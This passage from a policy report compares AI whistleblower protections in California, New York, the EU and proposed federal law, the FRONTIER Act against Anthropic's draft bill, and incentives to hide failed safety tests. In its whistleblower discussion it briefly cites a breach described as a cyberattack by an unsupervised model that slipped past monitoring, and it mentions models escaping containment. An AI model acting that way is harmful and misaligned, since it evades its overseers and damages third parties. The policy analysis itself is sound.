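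Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the transparency rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The first official summary of employees' reports is not due until January 2027, so there are no public figures yet on how many people have used the law or what came of their reports.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law already protects private employees who report a serious public danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states in offering this protection.

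The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for such reports in November 2025, and the directive has protected the people who make them from retaliation since August 2, 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

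US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposal had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. S. 1792 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

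| Law | Who has protection | Concerns that qualify | Who may receive the report | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act | Managers, certain colleagues, attorney general, federal authorities | Court orders and legal fees, besides remedies under other laws |
| New York labor law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
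| EU AI Act and directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Violations of the AI Act | The employer, authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Set by each country; the employer must justify the dismissal |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Employees; the defense-bill version clearly adds contractors | Violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security | Managers, federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

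None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. California exempts employees' reports and incident reports from its public records law, and will release only anonymous, combined information each year. The EU directive comes closest to protecting people who speak to the press, because it allows whistleblowers to go public if the authorities do not act in time, or if there is good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger.

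The federal proposal would fill a gap. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and told the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model fits one of SB 53's categories, but the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger has no such minimum, and courts have applied it for decades in cases about government employees.

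### Two bills on testing and blocking models

Whistleblowers can report only what they know, so Congress is also considering whether to send in outside evaluators. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senators were meanwhile discussing whether to make AI companies show that they take reasonable precautions, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

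On October 16 Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Both texts require outside evaluation, but they differ on who may do it and on how the government could stop a dangerous model.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a developer? | Organizations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organizations that register with the department and certify themselves |
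| What happens if an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk? | It must tell Commerce within 72 hours | It must tell Commerce within 72 hours |
| Who can block a model? | The secretary of commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| How much weight does the government's judgment carry in court? | A judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce |

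Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order before hearing the developer's objections. The order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing within the department. Courts could not normally intervene until the secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

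*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main objections to Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that a court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim nevertheless prefers its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

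Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He thought the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the thresholds for harm came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic also admitted its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

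Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace hazards because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down first and let the company challenge the decision afterward. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information inside the company. Anthropic has some reason to worry about abuse, since the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused some military uses. But the FRONTIER Act also limits abuse by making the emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

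The developer hires the evaluator under either plan, so some pressure to be lenient would remain. The FRONTIER Act counters this pressure by letting the government revoke the license of an evaluator whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected. An evaluator could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give evaluators a reason to report the problems they find in writing.

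The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, and it would override state rules on what developers disclose about catastrophic risk. If it displaced SB 53's disclosure rules, an employee in California could no longer report a violation of them. The state's general whistleblower law would still protect employees who reported that a company had violated the federal act. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would leave state whistleblower laws in place.

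### A test result missing from a system card

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company's framework counts this as a failed safety test. Her manager tells her to leave the result out of the system card.

Her rights under SB 53 depend first on her job. If her job is to assess catastrophic risks, the act covers her. If she is a software engineer who saw the result by chance, she can rely only on the general law. An outside contractor would not be a covered employee either.

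The company must summarize its test results by the day it releases the model, so the incomplete system card may not violate anything until then. She can still report a danger before the release if she has reasonable cause to believe the planned release creates a catastrophic risk. The general law also protects her if she refuses to help write a report that would be illegal. After the release, she can report the omission as a violation without proving that anyone is in danger.

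She could begin with the anonymous internal channel, but her concern could take up to three months to reach the directors, which may be too late if the launch is next week. Or she could go straight to the attorney general, who could investigate and sue. The company might reply that it had left out details to protect public safety. The act allows such redactions, but silently dropping a failed test does not count as one. The company must say what kind of information it removed and why, unless saying so would itself create the danger, and it must keep the full version for five years.

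The other rules would add less for her:

- New York's labor law probably would not protect someone who works in California. The RAISE Act will impose duties on her employer, but it gives her no new protection.
- If the company offers the model in Europe, she could send the result to the EU's AI Office anonymously. A California court would be unlikely to apply the EU's rules against dismissal, though a colleague in the company's Paris office could rely on them.
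- If S. 1792 passed, she could tell a federal agency or Congress about a substantial and specific danger, without having to show that it might kill more than 50 people.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator could demand the full test records and interview her. Nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for volunteering the information.

None of the American laws or bills clearly protects her if she gives the result to a newspaper. SB 53 would not protect her for telling METR either, because it does not list private evaluators among the people she may tell.

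If the test had instead shown that the model gave dangerous medical advice to one user in ten thousand, she would have far fewer options. That result has nothing to do with weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control, so SB 53 would not require the company to publish it. She would be protected for telling the attorney general only if the omission broke some other law, such as a ban on deceiving consumers.

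### What lawsuits and inquiries can reveal

If the engineer says nothing, the result may still come out in court after someone is hurt. Lawyers for the victims can demand internal emails and question managers under oath. Shapira calls this a second opinion, because the public has usually formed a first one from the news. Lawsuits are rarely the first public news of wrongdoing. In a study of financial misconduct that he cites, the filing was the first news in only 6.4 percent of cases.

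The second opinion is useful because outsiders often know what happened but not why. They have to guess whether a failure was an isolated mistake or a sign of how the company works, and they may punish the wrong company or punish too little. A court record can show what managers knew and when, which can help distinguish an honest mistake from willful disregard. It could show, for example, why OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed the warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. A false denial is also riskier for a company when a court record might later contradict it.

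But litigation can also help a company's reputation. Shapira found that the verdict in a case against Disney's directors harmed the company less than people had assumed. If a judge blames an executive who has already left, customers may even feel reassured that the problem is gone. Companies also try to distract the public with other stories, and reporters pass on only part of what comes out in court.

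Most cases never reach a verdict, and a settlement can keep the evidence from the public. Shapira argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, tends to accept large, quick settlements in return for releasing less of the damaging information. The agency can announce a big fine and the company avoids an embarrassing record, but the public learns less. NASA's settlement with Thiokol was a similar bargain, but by then the Rogers Commission had already published its evidence. An AI company that settled before any independent inquiry could keep much more hidden.

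Congress could make more of these cases possible. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a new assessment after a serious incident, which is closer to an official inquiry. It would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That might encourage qualified groups to take the job, but victims would have less power to punish a careless evaluator.

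### Confidential reports or publication?

Keeping reports confidential has advantages. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a published report might identify the engineer who sent it. Companies may also share more with a regulator that will not embarrass them, much as pilots report mistakes to NASA because the system shields them from punishment.

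A confidential warning is weaker in one respect, because it damages nobody's reputation. Customers cannot leave over a fault they never hear about, so the warning works only if the officials who receive it act on it. Marshall's managers heard the Thiokol engineers' warning and did not pass it on. Congress began to press Thiokol over its treatment of the engineers only after their testimony became public.

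In the earlier example, much depends on what officials do with a report. Suppose employees tell the attorney general about 30 percent of hidden test failures. If one in ten of these reports becomes public, the chance of exposure rises from 2 percent to about 5 percent, and hiding no longer pays. If only one in a hundred becomes public, the chance rises to 2.3 percent. The expected loss from hiding is then $46 million, still less than the $50 million cost of speaking up.

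California's combined annual reports will probably not make suppressed warnings much more likely to come out. Only a few companies build frontier models, so officials who want to keep a company anonymous will have to leave out most of the informative details. The FRONTIER Act has a better compromise. It would require developers to publish each evaluator's report within 30 days, with dangerous details and trade secrets removed, and would let officials challenge excessive redactions. The public could then learn that a model had failed a test without learning how to exploit the failure.

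### Do penalties discourage companies from looking?

Heavier penalties could lead developers to test less, as GM may have cut back on safety studies after juries punished it. Some current rules create this incentive. SB 53 requires developers to publish the results of the assessments their frameworks call for, but largely lets them choose the tests. It also fines a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague promise is safer than a demanding one. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time, or never faces a deadline at all.

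The wording of the bans on false statements also matters. The FRONTIER Act forbids "knowingly" giving inaccurate information in a report on a new model, and a company cannot knowingly misreport a danger it has not studied. California's SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk even if the company did not know they were misleading, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Calling a model safe without checking might not count as reasonable, so ignorance is a less reliable defense under SB 53.

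Neither law punishes a company merely because its model fails a test, which should limit how much the laws discourage companies from looking for dangers. The more the penalty for concealing a bad result exceeds the penalty for the result itself, the less a developer has to fear from looking. Licensed evaluators would reduce the problem further, because they could examine dangers that the company preferred not to study. But they would do this only if their license required serious tests, so the dispute over self-certification matters more than the size of the fines.
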